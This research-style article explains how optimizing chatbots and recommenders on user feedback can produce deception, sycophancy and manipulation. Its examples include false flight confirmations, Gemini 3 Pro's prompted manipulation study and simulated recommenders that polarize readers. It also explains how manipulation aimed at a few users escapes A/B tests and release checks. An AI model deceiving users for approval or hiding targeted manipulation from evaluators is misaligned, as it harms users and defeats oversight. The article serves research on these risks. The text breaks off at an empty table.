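# Manipulation that emerges when AI systems are optimized against real user feedback

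## How user feedback shapes an AI system, and what counts as manipulation

AI systems that learn from their users' reactions can come to mislead, flatter or change those users, even when nobody asks them to, because doing so sometimes earns better reactions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a flight to New York, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The user will be annoyed and press thumbs down if the chatbot reports the error, but will press thumbs up if it says the booking went through. By the time the user learns the truth at the airport days later, the rating is already in the training data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated users in this kind of situation and found that the chatbots learned to lie.

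A thumbs up or thumbs down is one kind of user feedback, a term that covers any signal from the people who use a system, including ratings, emoji reactions, the length of a conversation, and a return visit the next week. These signals often track quality. For example, most people who press thumbs up on a booking presumably have a booking. But sometimes the signal doesn't match the user's interest, and whether a system ends up exploiting those cases depends on how the feedback reaches it.

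### Three routes from feedback to behaviour

A chatbot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its outputs. In a language model, the policy is a probability for each possible reply, given the conversation so far. Training changes the policy to increase a number called the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an output, and use its predictions in place of new ratings. Errors that people miss when rating outputs also affect the reward model. If users have rewarded false confirmations because they could not see the error, the reward model will score false confirmations highly too.

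Suppose that after a failed booking, the chatbot admits the error 95% of the time and falsely confirms the ticket 5% of the time, and that users give a thumbs up to 20% of the admissions and 80% of the false confirmations.

The most direct route is training on ratings. A developer might keep only the conversations that earned a thumbs up and train the model to imitate them. Out of 100 failed bookings, 19 admissions and 4 false confirmations make it into the training data, so a model that copies this mix will lie in 4 cases out of 23, or 17%. Another round takes it to 46%, then 77%, then 93%. Each round multiplies the odds of a lie by four, the ratio of 80 to 20:

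odds after a round = odds before × (approval rate of lies ÷ approval rate of admissions)

Real methods are more elaborate. Many also make replies that earned a thumbs down less likely, or use a reward model. They still reinforce whatever scores better, but only if the model already produces it sometimes. If a chatbot never told users that a failed booking had succeeded, ratings could not reinforce that behavior.

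Feedback can also change what users see without changing the policy. The developer samples several replies to the same message from the model, scores them with the reward model, and sends the user the highest-scoring one. The original policy gives a false confirmation 5% of the time, so 16 samples include at least one false confirmation 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). If the reward model ranks a false confirmation above the honest admissions, the user receives the false confirmation.

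The remaining way user feedback shapes an AI system is by influencing which model the company launches. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares how they rate it, how much they use it (engagement), and what share of them return after a set period (retention). Neither model learns anything during the test. Suppose version A falsely confirms 5% of failed bookings and version B falsely confirms 20%. If users give a thumbs up in 32% of these conversations with B and 23% with A, and the versions are otherwise equal, the company launches B to everyone.

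Optimization here means any process that favours outputs or models that score higher on a signal. It need not look like training on users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises this possibility for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees. Each model may optimize only short-term clicks, while the company's repeated retraining and tuning favours the versions whose longer-run influence on users brings in the most money. The time span also matters, because no recommender can make a person addicted with one recommendation, but a capable system that optimizes over many steps could do so gradually.

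### What sets users apart from paid annotators

Developers have usually paid annotators to judge a model's outputs. User feedback is free, and according to the LessWrong post *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing*, there is potentially much more of it and some companies already train on it. Williams and colleagues add that the model can keep learning without more costly labelling, that satisfied users are good for business, and that feedback from individuals lets the model adapt to each person's tastes.

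That last attraction is also a danger. A model generally has no information about the annotator who will grade its reply, so it can only pick up tricks that work on annotators on average. With users it has the conversation, and perhaps a stored profile, and the person who wrote the message is the person who will rate the answer. A model can therefore learn one way of behaving for most people and another for the gameable users, those whom it can lead to give positive feedback by harmful means. (The difference shrinks when annotators hold conversations with the model themselves, since they then reveal something about who they are.)

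People may reward an answer that doesn't benefit them for several reasons. Williams and colleagues mention that users may like validation, give too little weight to effects that show up later, or not know what the chatbot did behind the scenes, as with the failed booking. Some users may also give malicious ratings to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

Annotators have weaknesses too. Carroll and colleagues suggest that many chatbots' authoritative tone, even when they are wrong, may come from annotators who approved confident text without catching its errors. Williams and colleagues still expect annotators to be harder to manipulate than users, because the model knows less about them. But the user, unlike the annotator, eventually discovers the lie on arriving at the airport without a ticket. A thumbs up given during the conversation comes too early to penalize that lie, but a signal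 the company collects late enough, such as whether the customer ever comes back, could.

### Manipulation, deception and sycophancy

A chatbot may talk a user out of a trip by pointing to a real hurricane forecast or by inventing a hurricane. Both influence the user, but only the invention is manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the acceptable kind of influence, rational persuasion, as using transparent goals, relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeding only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny.

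Philosophers disagree about how manipulation works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts roughly into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose account belongs with the first family, define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in a way the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Robert Noggle's 1996 account is closer to trickery. In his view, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet (a belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation), and manipulating people means trying to make their states of mind fall short of those standards.

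The false confirmation counts as manipulation on both views, since it is hidden and plants a false belief. Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose a companion chatbot answers a user's goodbye by writing how lonely it will be. Most people would call this guilt trip manipulative, but the user can see what the chatbot is doing and may believe nothing false. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are the standard objection to the hidden-influence view, and nagging and peer pressure are also a problem for the trickery view. Noggle's later work, from 2025, tries to cover these cases by treating manipulation as inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement.

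A broad working definition of manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, for example by deception or by exploiting a weakness. This covers both lies and guilt trips, but it can also cover influence that few people consider manipulative, such as graphic pictures of the harms of smoking, which appeal more to feeling than to reason. Nobody has found a clean rule that separates such cases from manipulation, so borderline examples have to be argued one by one.

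Carroll et al. and Akbulut et al. both classify deception as a special case of manipulation that works through a false belief. Manipulation can also use only true statements. Carroll et al. give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent, real crashes. Coercion takes away a person's acceptable options but leaves their reasoning intact, so people who give in to a threat can usually explain why they did.

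Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It overlaps with manipulation, but the two are not the same. A chatbot that calls a weak business plan brilliant is sycophantic whatever effect the praise has, and it is also manipulative if the praise works by suppressing doubts the user would otherwise have followed up. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it remained unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning (training by reward) and how much from the text the model first learned from. The origin of manipulation in general is also partly unclear, because a language model can imitate the manipulation it has read in novels and web pages. Manipulative output alone is therefore weak evidence that user feedback caused it. Comparing the same model before and after optimization provides much better evidence.

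### Incentive and intent

Carroll and colleagues informally say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the system's reward during training. Researchers make this precise with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and some nodes mark the system's decisions and its reward. A system has an incentive to influence a variable if a path of arrows leads from its actions through that variable to its reward. For the booking assistant, one path runs from the chatbot's actions to an actual ticket, then to the user's belief that there is a ticket, then to the rating. A shorter path runs from the chatbot's reply directly to the belief and then to the rating, and it is the only one left when the tool fails.

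An incentive to manipulate users does not guarantee that a system will do so. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may not exploit the incentive if it has too little data, too little training or limited capability, or if optimisation settles on another strategy. An incentive is grounds for suspicion, but only a training run or an observation of a deployed system can show that manipulation followed.

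An incentive and enough optimization can explain how a manipulative strategy arises, without any intent on the model's part. In the worked example, copying the responses users approved was enough to raise false confirmations from 5% to 93%, and the arithmetic would be the same for a model with no representation of users.

Whether the result counts as manipulation is a separate question, and many definitions require intent. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's manipulator as an agent who intentionally influences another's attitudes. Akbulut and colleagues write that manipulation involves "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. Other philosophers require less. According to Marcia Baron, a manipulator need only aim at getting their way and be reckless about the means, and need not be aware of that aim. Kate Manne describes a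 woman, Joan, whose extravagant gifts to neglectful relatives work as guilt trips, although she does not consciously intend to make anyone feel guilty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries variations of a platform's interface and keeps whichever raises engagement, which is close to an automated A/B test. If the algorithm settles on elements that would count as manipulation had a human chosen them deliberately, does it manipulate? One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and answer no, or say that machines manipulate in a looser sense. Michael Klenk proposes defining manipulation by a lack of concern for whether one's influence gives people reasons, and an engagement-maximizing algorithm fits that description well. A related answer traces the manipulation to a designer who took too little care.

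Carroll and colleagues see problems both in requiring intent for manipulation and in leaving it out. In their sense, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, which implies no claim about machine minds. Researchers have no agreed way to measure even that. But a definition without intent would include accidents, such as a harmful reply that a model produces once while trying things at random during training. Carroll and colleagues discuss one approach, which is to check whether a system adapts when the effects of its actions change. For the booking assistant, this would mean retraining it with users who can see the tool's error message. If the lies disappear once they no longer earn reward, they were a response to the reward and not an accident. This check reveals little about whether the model planned anything, but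 for most practical purposes it doesn't need to, since the user has no ticket either way. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers stay responsible for what their systems do, even when the systems have intent in this sense.

Lawmakers have also not settled whether manipulation must be purposeful. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes it, covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. The first phrase refers to purpose, but an effect alone satisfies the second, so a chatbot that learned to manipulate from user ratings would satisfy the second more easily.

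### Gaming the ratings and changing the raters

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways for a system to collect reward without doing its task. Reward gaming exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward. Reward tampering changes the process. Their toy example is a grid on which an agent should push diamonds, and no rocks, into a goal area. Its reward at each moment is

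R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the area)

where the designer wants θ_diamond = +1 and θ_rock = −1. Two tiles on the grid flip these parameters between −1 and +1 whenever the agent stands on them. The best strategy for a standard reward-maximizing agent is to set both to +1 and then push everything into the goal area. If the designer had mistakenly set θ_rock to +1 from the start, an agent that gathered rocks would only be gaming the reward.

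When an AI system is trained on user feedback, a person's judgement is part of the process that computes the reward. Feedback gaming means getting positive feedback in ways that do not serve the user. It exploits existing flaws in the feedback, such as when the user cannot see an error, enjoys praise, or rates too early. Feedback tampering changes the person who gives the feedback. For example, if a companion chatbot gradually convinced a lonely user that nobody else understands them, its later ratings would come from someone with different standards. The clearest case of tampering is a lasting preference shift, in which the system's outputs change what a user wants.

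Reward gaming and tampering call for different remedies. If users see the error message, a false confirmation no longer earns good feedback. Disclosure helps much less after tampering, because a fully informed person may now sincerely prefer what the system supplies. Everitt and Hutter also describe a drawback to a promising remedy for reward gaming, which is to let the user keep giving feedback so that each new exploit can be corrected. This gives the system an ongoing incentive to influence the feedback.

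Definitions of feedback tampering vary. Everitt and Hutter use the term for any case in which an agent manipulates the user into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting the user. Read literally, this includes the lie about the ticket. Williams and colleagues call that lie feedback gaming, and describe such gaming as an expression of feedback tampering. A narrower definition covers only cases in which the person's way of judging has changed. The lie falls outside it because it changed what the user believed about one booking, but the user still wanted a ticket and would still have pressed thumbs down on learning that there was none.

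## What a test of a fixed, prompted model can and cannot show: Google DeepMind's 2026 study

Researchers can study manipulation by AI without training a model on anyone's feedback, by giving a finished model instructions and measuring its effect on people. The model is fixed, meaning that its policy stays the same however the participants react. Akbulut and colleagues ran a large test of this kind for Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants and the language model Gemini 3 Pro. They found that the model could change people's beliefs, and some of their choices, when instructed to. Because the model could not learn from the participants, the experiment could not show whether a model would learn to do this from user feedback.

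### Nine studies, three conditions

The team ran nine studies, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India). Participants first placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, this was their support for a policy; in finance, their preferred split of a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one; and in health, their preference between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions.

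In both steering conditions, participants chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and hidden instructions gave the model a goal, such as persuading the participant to favour the risky fund. Under explicit steering, the instructions also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, they did not ask for manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Instead of using a chatbot, the control group read flip cards that favoured one side.

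Afterwards, participants gave their view again and made two decisions that seemed to have consequences. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. The other involved money. In the UK policy study, people could donate part of a £3 bonus to a civic group. In finance, they could stake an extra bonus on their chosen investment plan, and in health, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the civic groups, funds and supplements, and debriefed everyone at the end.

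Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the model tried to manipulate, whether or not it succeeded. They had a second language model read every reply from the policy conversations and mark any of eight tactics, which they call manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, and sowing doubt about the user's own perception.

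### More manipulation, but not much more effect

The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the counts reported by Akbulut and colleagues. "Changed sides" covers people who started opposed to the goal and crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Strengthened view" covers people who started neutral or in agreement and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

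| Subject and outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
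| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, the chatbot clearly influenced both beliefs and decisions about money more than the flip cards did. In public policy, it shifted beliefs and won more petition signatures, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, the explicitly steered model got more people to reverse their views than the cards did, while the non-explicitly steered model strengthened fewer people's views. Results also varied by country, mostly between India and the other two countries.

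These comparisons mix manipulation with ordinary persuasion, since a participant who changed sides after hearing a good argument also counts. The researchers also suggest that in finance the conversation itself may have engaged people more than static cards could. The comparison between the two chatbot conditions is more informative about manipulation itself. In public policy, the only subject where the researchers counted manipulative cues, the cues appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but the two conditions did not differ significantly on any outcome.

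The links between particular cues and outcomes were also mixed. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned an out-group or sowed doubt about the user's environment. No cue was significantly associated with what people did. The model may have used guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting, so the results don't show that guilt trips made people less likely to change their beliefs. Errors in counting the cues may also hide real links, since the judging model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of hard cases.

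### Why the strategies could not emerge

Gemini 3 Pro was not trained on the results of its conversations during the study, so it could not discover a manipulative strategy by trying different approaches across conversations and using the successful ones more often. Of the 10,101 participants, 6,812 talked to the model, and all of them met the same policy. The model could adjust to what a person wrote within a conversation, but it carried nothing over to the next one. If a chance remark about a participant's late mother had led that person to donate the whole bonus, the model would have been no more likely to bring up anyone else's mother. Training on donations would have reinforced that kind of accidental success.

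The tactics the model did use came from its instructions and its earlier training. Akbulut and colleagues measured the effect of the instructions in conversations with simulated participants. The model used manipulative cues in 1.9% of replies when they asked it to help the person decide, 22.3% when they gave it a covert goal, and 64.5% when they told it to manipulate. The model itself did not change, so the whole difference comes from the prompt. If its developers trained it on human ratings, that optimization may well have produced some of its tactics, but a test of one finished model cannot show how much it contributed.

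The researchers also had to decide in advance which tactics to count. They drew their eight cues from earlier work and consultations with experts, and the list is sensible for political persuasion. But optimization can reinforce tactics that nobody thought to list. The eight cues don't include flattery or falsely confirming a booking, so a chatbot that had learned to praise every business plan could score near zero on this count.

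Finally, the outcomes in the study differ from the signals that companies optimize. The model's task was to move people towards a position the researchers had assigned, but a chatbot trained on thumbs up is not rewarded for persuading people. If a user opposes a policy, agreeing with them may earn a better rating than arguing to change their mind. A model that had become very good at pleasing its users might therefore do badly on the "changed sides" measure.

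Akbulut and colleagues collected something close to a user rating, but did not feed it back to the model. They asked participants how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the chatbot was helpful. In public policy the average was 4.25 under non-explicit steering and 4.24 under explicit steering, even though explicit steering produced more manipulation. In finance the explicitly steered model scored higher (4.06 against 3.90), and in health much higher (3.16 against 2.71). A developer who chose between the two prompts on these ratings alone would have had no reason to reject the manipulative one in public policy, and would have picked it in finance and health, whatever the reason for its higher scores. It isn't clear that manipulation was the reason. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safeguards on health topics made the model duller, and an explicit instruction may have partly offset that.

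### A large effect on a few users

Averages cause a further problem, because a strategy can work very well on a few people and barely change the overall figures. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users give it a thumbs up. A new version has learned a trick that works on 5% of users, the gameable ones, and raises their approval from 70% to 95%. Everyone else stays at 70%. The new average is

0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 95% = 71.25%

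How many ratings would an A/B test need to detect this rise of 1.25 percentage points? Experimenters commonly ask for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and a 5% significance level, which is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. A rule of thumb for these settings is

ratings per version ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the starting approval rate and d is the difference to detect. With p = 0.70 and d = 0.0125, the answer is about 21,500 ratings for each version, assuming one rating per user. (The 16 rounds up 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match the chosen significance and power. The fuller formula gives about 20,800.)

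A service that collects a million ratings a day would need about an hour to gather enough for both versions to detect the 1.25-point rise. The study by Akbulut and colleagues was large by laboratory standards, with between 1,020 and 1,220 people per condition in each subject area. With 1,200 people per version, an experimenter would detect that rise only about one time in ten. The smallest difference the experimenter could reliably detect is around 5 points, which would require the trick to work on about a fifth of all users.

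The trick has a large effect on the people it works on, though. If researchers knew in advance which users were gameable, they could detect a jump from 70% to 95% with a few dozen of them per version. Researchers usually don't know, although the model may be able to identify these users from the conversation.

Training also reinforces differences in approval whether or not they are statistically significant. By the same arithmetic as in the booking example, each round of training on approved conversations multiplies the odds that the model uses the trick with gameable users by 95/70, or about 1.36. If the model starts by using the trick in 5% of its conversations with them, it will use it in more than half after ten rounds. The other users don't slow this down, because they approve equally often whether or not the model uses the trick.

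The company may never notice, because its A/B test shows a gain of 1.25 points, the same result it would show if the update had made the chatbot slightly more useful to everyone. Some laboratory teams have added the missing optimization themselves, in experiments that train models to win over buyers, voters or evaluators.

### Does telling a model to manipulate give an upper bound?

One could defend the fixed-model test by arguing that explicit prompting shows the worst case. If a model told to manipulate people can shift their views only by a limited amount, the same model should do less damage when nobody asks it to manipulate them.

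A worst-case test is informative only if the model cooperates, and Gemini 3 Pro generally does. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that it complied with almost any persuasion request they made, without a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards). So refusals probably had little effect on Google DeepMind's results, except perhaps on health. The test also suits the threat Google had in mind, a person who deliberately uses a model to manipulate others. King (2026) describes the study as simulated misuse in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of it, and cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

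However, the argument does not establish a bound on what optimization could produce. A model instructed to manipulate produces what its training data presents as manipulation, which may not be what works. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the prompted model's most frequent cues, but they were associated with less belief change. If those appeals made people less likely to change their beliefs, a model trained on belief change would drop them and become more effective than the prompted model. If they had no effect, the prompted model was using them needlessly. In either case, there is little reason to think that the prompted model had reached its limit.

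Akbulut and colleagues did not use the harshest possible prompt with real people. They note that they could make the model more adversarial with simulated participants than would have been acceptable with human ones. That restraint was right, but it means the human results don't set an upper limit even on what prompting can do.

A model with limited persuasive ability could also still game user feedback. The chatbot that falsely confirms a flight needs no persuasive skill, because the user already expects the booking to go through. A model could come last in a persuasion test and still tell that lie every time. Even if the average effect does have a ceiling, a minority of users could be seriously harmed. In the example above, a gain of 25 points among gameable users adds only 1.25 points to the average.

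### Testing the trained model before release

A more promising approach is to test the model after the optimization has run. Whatever the model learned in training is then part of its policy, so a fixed-model test can in principle find it, and the testers don't need to know how the model learned it. If they also test the version from before the optimization, they can attribute the behaviour to the training.

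Google already tests models before release and compares them with their predecessors. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an early form of the Akbulut method, used with 610 participants in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both under adversarial instructions and when merely prompted to help a simulated user decide. It was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour, and Google concluded that it was not near the alert threshold. The comparison is useful, but it cannot show what caused the rise in cues, because the two models differ in far more than any training on user feedback. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again has a chapter on harmful manipulation, which it places under misuse.

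The main difficulty is bringing out the learned behaviour. In both Google studies with human participants, everyone who chatted with the model got a version instructed to persuade them. This is the right choice for studying misuse, but it replaces the learned strategy with an instructed one, and testers would need to see the learned strategy to study feedback gaming.

Even with an ordinary prompt, testers would probably miss manipulation aimed at a small share of users. In Google's release test, 421 of the 610 participants were in the adversarial condition. If 5% of people are gameable, about 21 of those participants would be. Suppose the trained model manipulates in half of its replies to them and in none of its replies to anyone else. Cues would then appear in 2.5% of all replies, which is too low to cause alarm. It is far below the 8.8% that Gemini 3 Pro produced under non-explicit steering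 and only slightly above the 1.9% it produced when simply helping simulated users. Standard benchmarks have already missed manipulation that models had learned from feedback.

Timing also matters, because most user feedback arrives after a model's first release, as do the retraining and A/B testing that rely on it. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks, Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It reassesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and if the change could undermine the case for accepting the risk. An update that made a chatbot readier to flatter people, without making it more capable, might not qualify. Google also monitors models after release and has other safety practices for risks outside the framework, which might still catch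 such an update.

To cover feedback gaming, then, a developer would have to repeat the test on every update trained or chosen using user feedback, with the product's ordinary prompt. It would have a big advantage over an outside laboratory because it has the ratings. It could find the kinds of conversation in which approval had risen most since the previous version and read those first.

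## Simulated recommender systems that learn to change their users

Simulations can include the training step that tests of a fixed model leave out. Researchers build artificial users, train a system on their reactions, and compare the users before and after. Much of this work concerns recommender systems, which may gradually change what people like through what they show them day after day, rather than by lying to them.

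### Why the optimization horizon matters

A recommender's horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts in its training. Suppose a video app makes two recommendations to a user who clicks on science videos 50% of the time and on celebrity gossip 30% of the time. Suppose also that seeing one gossip video gives this user a taste for gossip, raising that click rate to 80%.

A recommender rewarded only for the next click compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows science, both times. A recommender rewarded for the total compares whole sequences:

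science, then science: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected clicks

gossip, then gossip: 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 expected clicks

The recommender gives up 0.2 clicks now to gain 0.3 later. Over 30 recommendations, cultivating the taste for gossip yields 23.5 clicks instead of 15. If forming the taste took three gossip videos, cultivating it would lose clicks over four recommendations, break even over five, and gain clicks over six or more. The gain comes entirely from the changed taste, since two gossip videos would get only 0.6 clicks under the user's original tastes.

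Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider a user with two possible sets of preferences and a system that can irreversibly switch the user from one to the other. If the average reward the system can get after the switch is higher than the best it can get without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. The higher average reward eventually makes up for any fixed loss of reward from making the switch.

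A short horizon does not fully protect users, though. A recommender with a horizon of one shows clickbait because it wins the next click, even though it later erodes users' trust in the site. A recommender with a longer horizon may avoid it, and according to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A short-horizon system can also accidentally change users' tastes by showing them a lot of what they already click on.

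Companies optimize recommender systems for both short-term and long-term outcomes. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says the industry commonly trains systems on the chance of a brief engagement, but it also describes work at Spotify that optimizes for listening habits over months. *RecoMind* (2025) reports growing interest in using reinforcement learning to optimize over longer periods, and warns that moving from existing systems is costly and risky.

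### How selection can lengthen a short horizon

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that a system trained only on the next click can still learn to change its users for later gain. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender meant to predict clicks can raise its accuracy by predicting better, but also by making users' interests more predictable or by driving away the users it predicts badly.

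Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. A change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive. To detect this, they built very simple "unit tests", including a game that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on its current move and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
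| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting raises an agent's current reward by half a point and lowers its next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers trained the agents on the current round's reward only, so the agents should defect. An agent that cooperates is giving up reward now for more reward later, much as the long-horizon recommender did with gossip.

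Under ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning (learning that tunes another learning process). It trains many copies of an agent in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward had not changed. An agent that is cooperating when selection happens probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it scores well and is copied. The same pattern appeared in a prediction task where a deliberately bad guess about one number made another number easier to predict later.

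Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without meta-learning. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and set it to ignore all future reward. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it credited its current cooperation with the reward that its previous cooperation had earned.

The team then built a toy news site. At each step, one type of user visits, a small neural network picks the top article, and the user clicks on something. The user's interest in the top article's topic always rises, and their loyalty to the site rises or falls with their interest in that article. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 copies of the recommender and a selection every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders more accurate sooner. It also made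 users' interests drift faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, selection was associated with less drift. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong systems can exploit the incentive, which suggests that a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence that a stronger successor will behave well.

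This result gives some support to the worry that A/B tests can optimize for long-run influence even when each model optimizes only for clicks. The analogy is loose because a company that compares two versions every few weeks selects much less intensively than a process that culls 20 copies every ten steps. Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. It rotates the learners among separate copies of the environment, so a learner that gives up immediate reward to change a group of users does not receive the later reward. Context swapping nearly eliminated the problem in the unit tests but did not work well on the news site.

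### A news recommender that polarizes its readers

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first released in 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans had the recommender itself optimize over a long horizon. They say that a recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect users' preferences. In a simulation, a researcher can check this directly by switching off that effect and retraining the recommender.

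Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender offers a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and 10% for each of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans added one rule about change, which is that each post from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on social media research which found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

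The arithmetic resembles the gossip example. If each right-wing post multiplied the click rate by 1.1, seven of them would bring the strong left user to the limit. The recommender would get about 0.7 clicks from those seven posts and 17 from the remaining 23, compared with 12 from showing left-wing posts all 30 times.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning agent and tested it for 10,000 rounds on each kind of user. With left-wing users, it showed left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the users' political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them, and in the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts to users who had become more left-wing. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because the polarization rule did not apply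 to them. The same three phases appeared with partisan users whose profiles were not used in training.

A much cruder policy, which recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the agent kept converging on the polarizing strategy when a safer one would have done about as well. But the crude policy also polarizes its users somewhat and gains reward from doing so, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side. A fairer benchmark would be the best policy that never shows opposing posts to partisans.

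Kasirzadeh and Evans also disagree that this is a kind of reward tampering. A recommender's reward function counts clicks, and polarizing a user changes the user, who is part of the environment, but not how clicks are counted. Several proposed cures for reward tampering require that the user's true preferences not affect what the system observes, but a recommender learns from those effects. One cure that could in principle carry over is to model the user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the clicks that this model predicts. But a user who later became interested in politics independently would then keep getting a feed based on their old preferences.

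### Estimating preference shifts and penalizing them

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that aims to let users' preferences change while discouraging the system from driving the change. The method combines a forecast with a penalty.

The forecast uses logs of what a platform showed people and what they chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. A fixed formula, the choice model, turns those preferences into a predicted choice from the next set of items. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the logs. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it pick items for the simulated user, add the predicted choice to the history, and repeat.

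The penalty relies on "safe shifts", changes in preference that the designers have some reason to trust. Carroll and colleagues propose two crude candidates. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call the natural shift, is the change that would occur under a recommender that picks at random. They measure a recommender's departure from a safe shift by how much less the user would have valued the same items under the safe preferences. For the two gossip videos, the departure from the user's initial preferences is 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. The training objective adds the value under each set of safe preferences to ordinary engagement. With initial preferences alone and equal weights, gossip scores 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7 and science scores 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, so the objective favors science.

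In the simulation, preferences are directions on a circle. All users start near 130 degrees and drift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. Users choose more predictably in two regions of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement there. The table shows average totals over ten-step sessions, with each recommender trained and scored on the true simulated users.

| Measure | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalized | Long horizon, penalized |
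|---|---|---|---|---|
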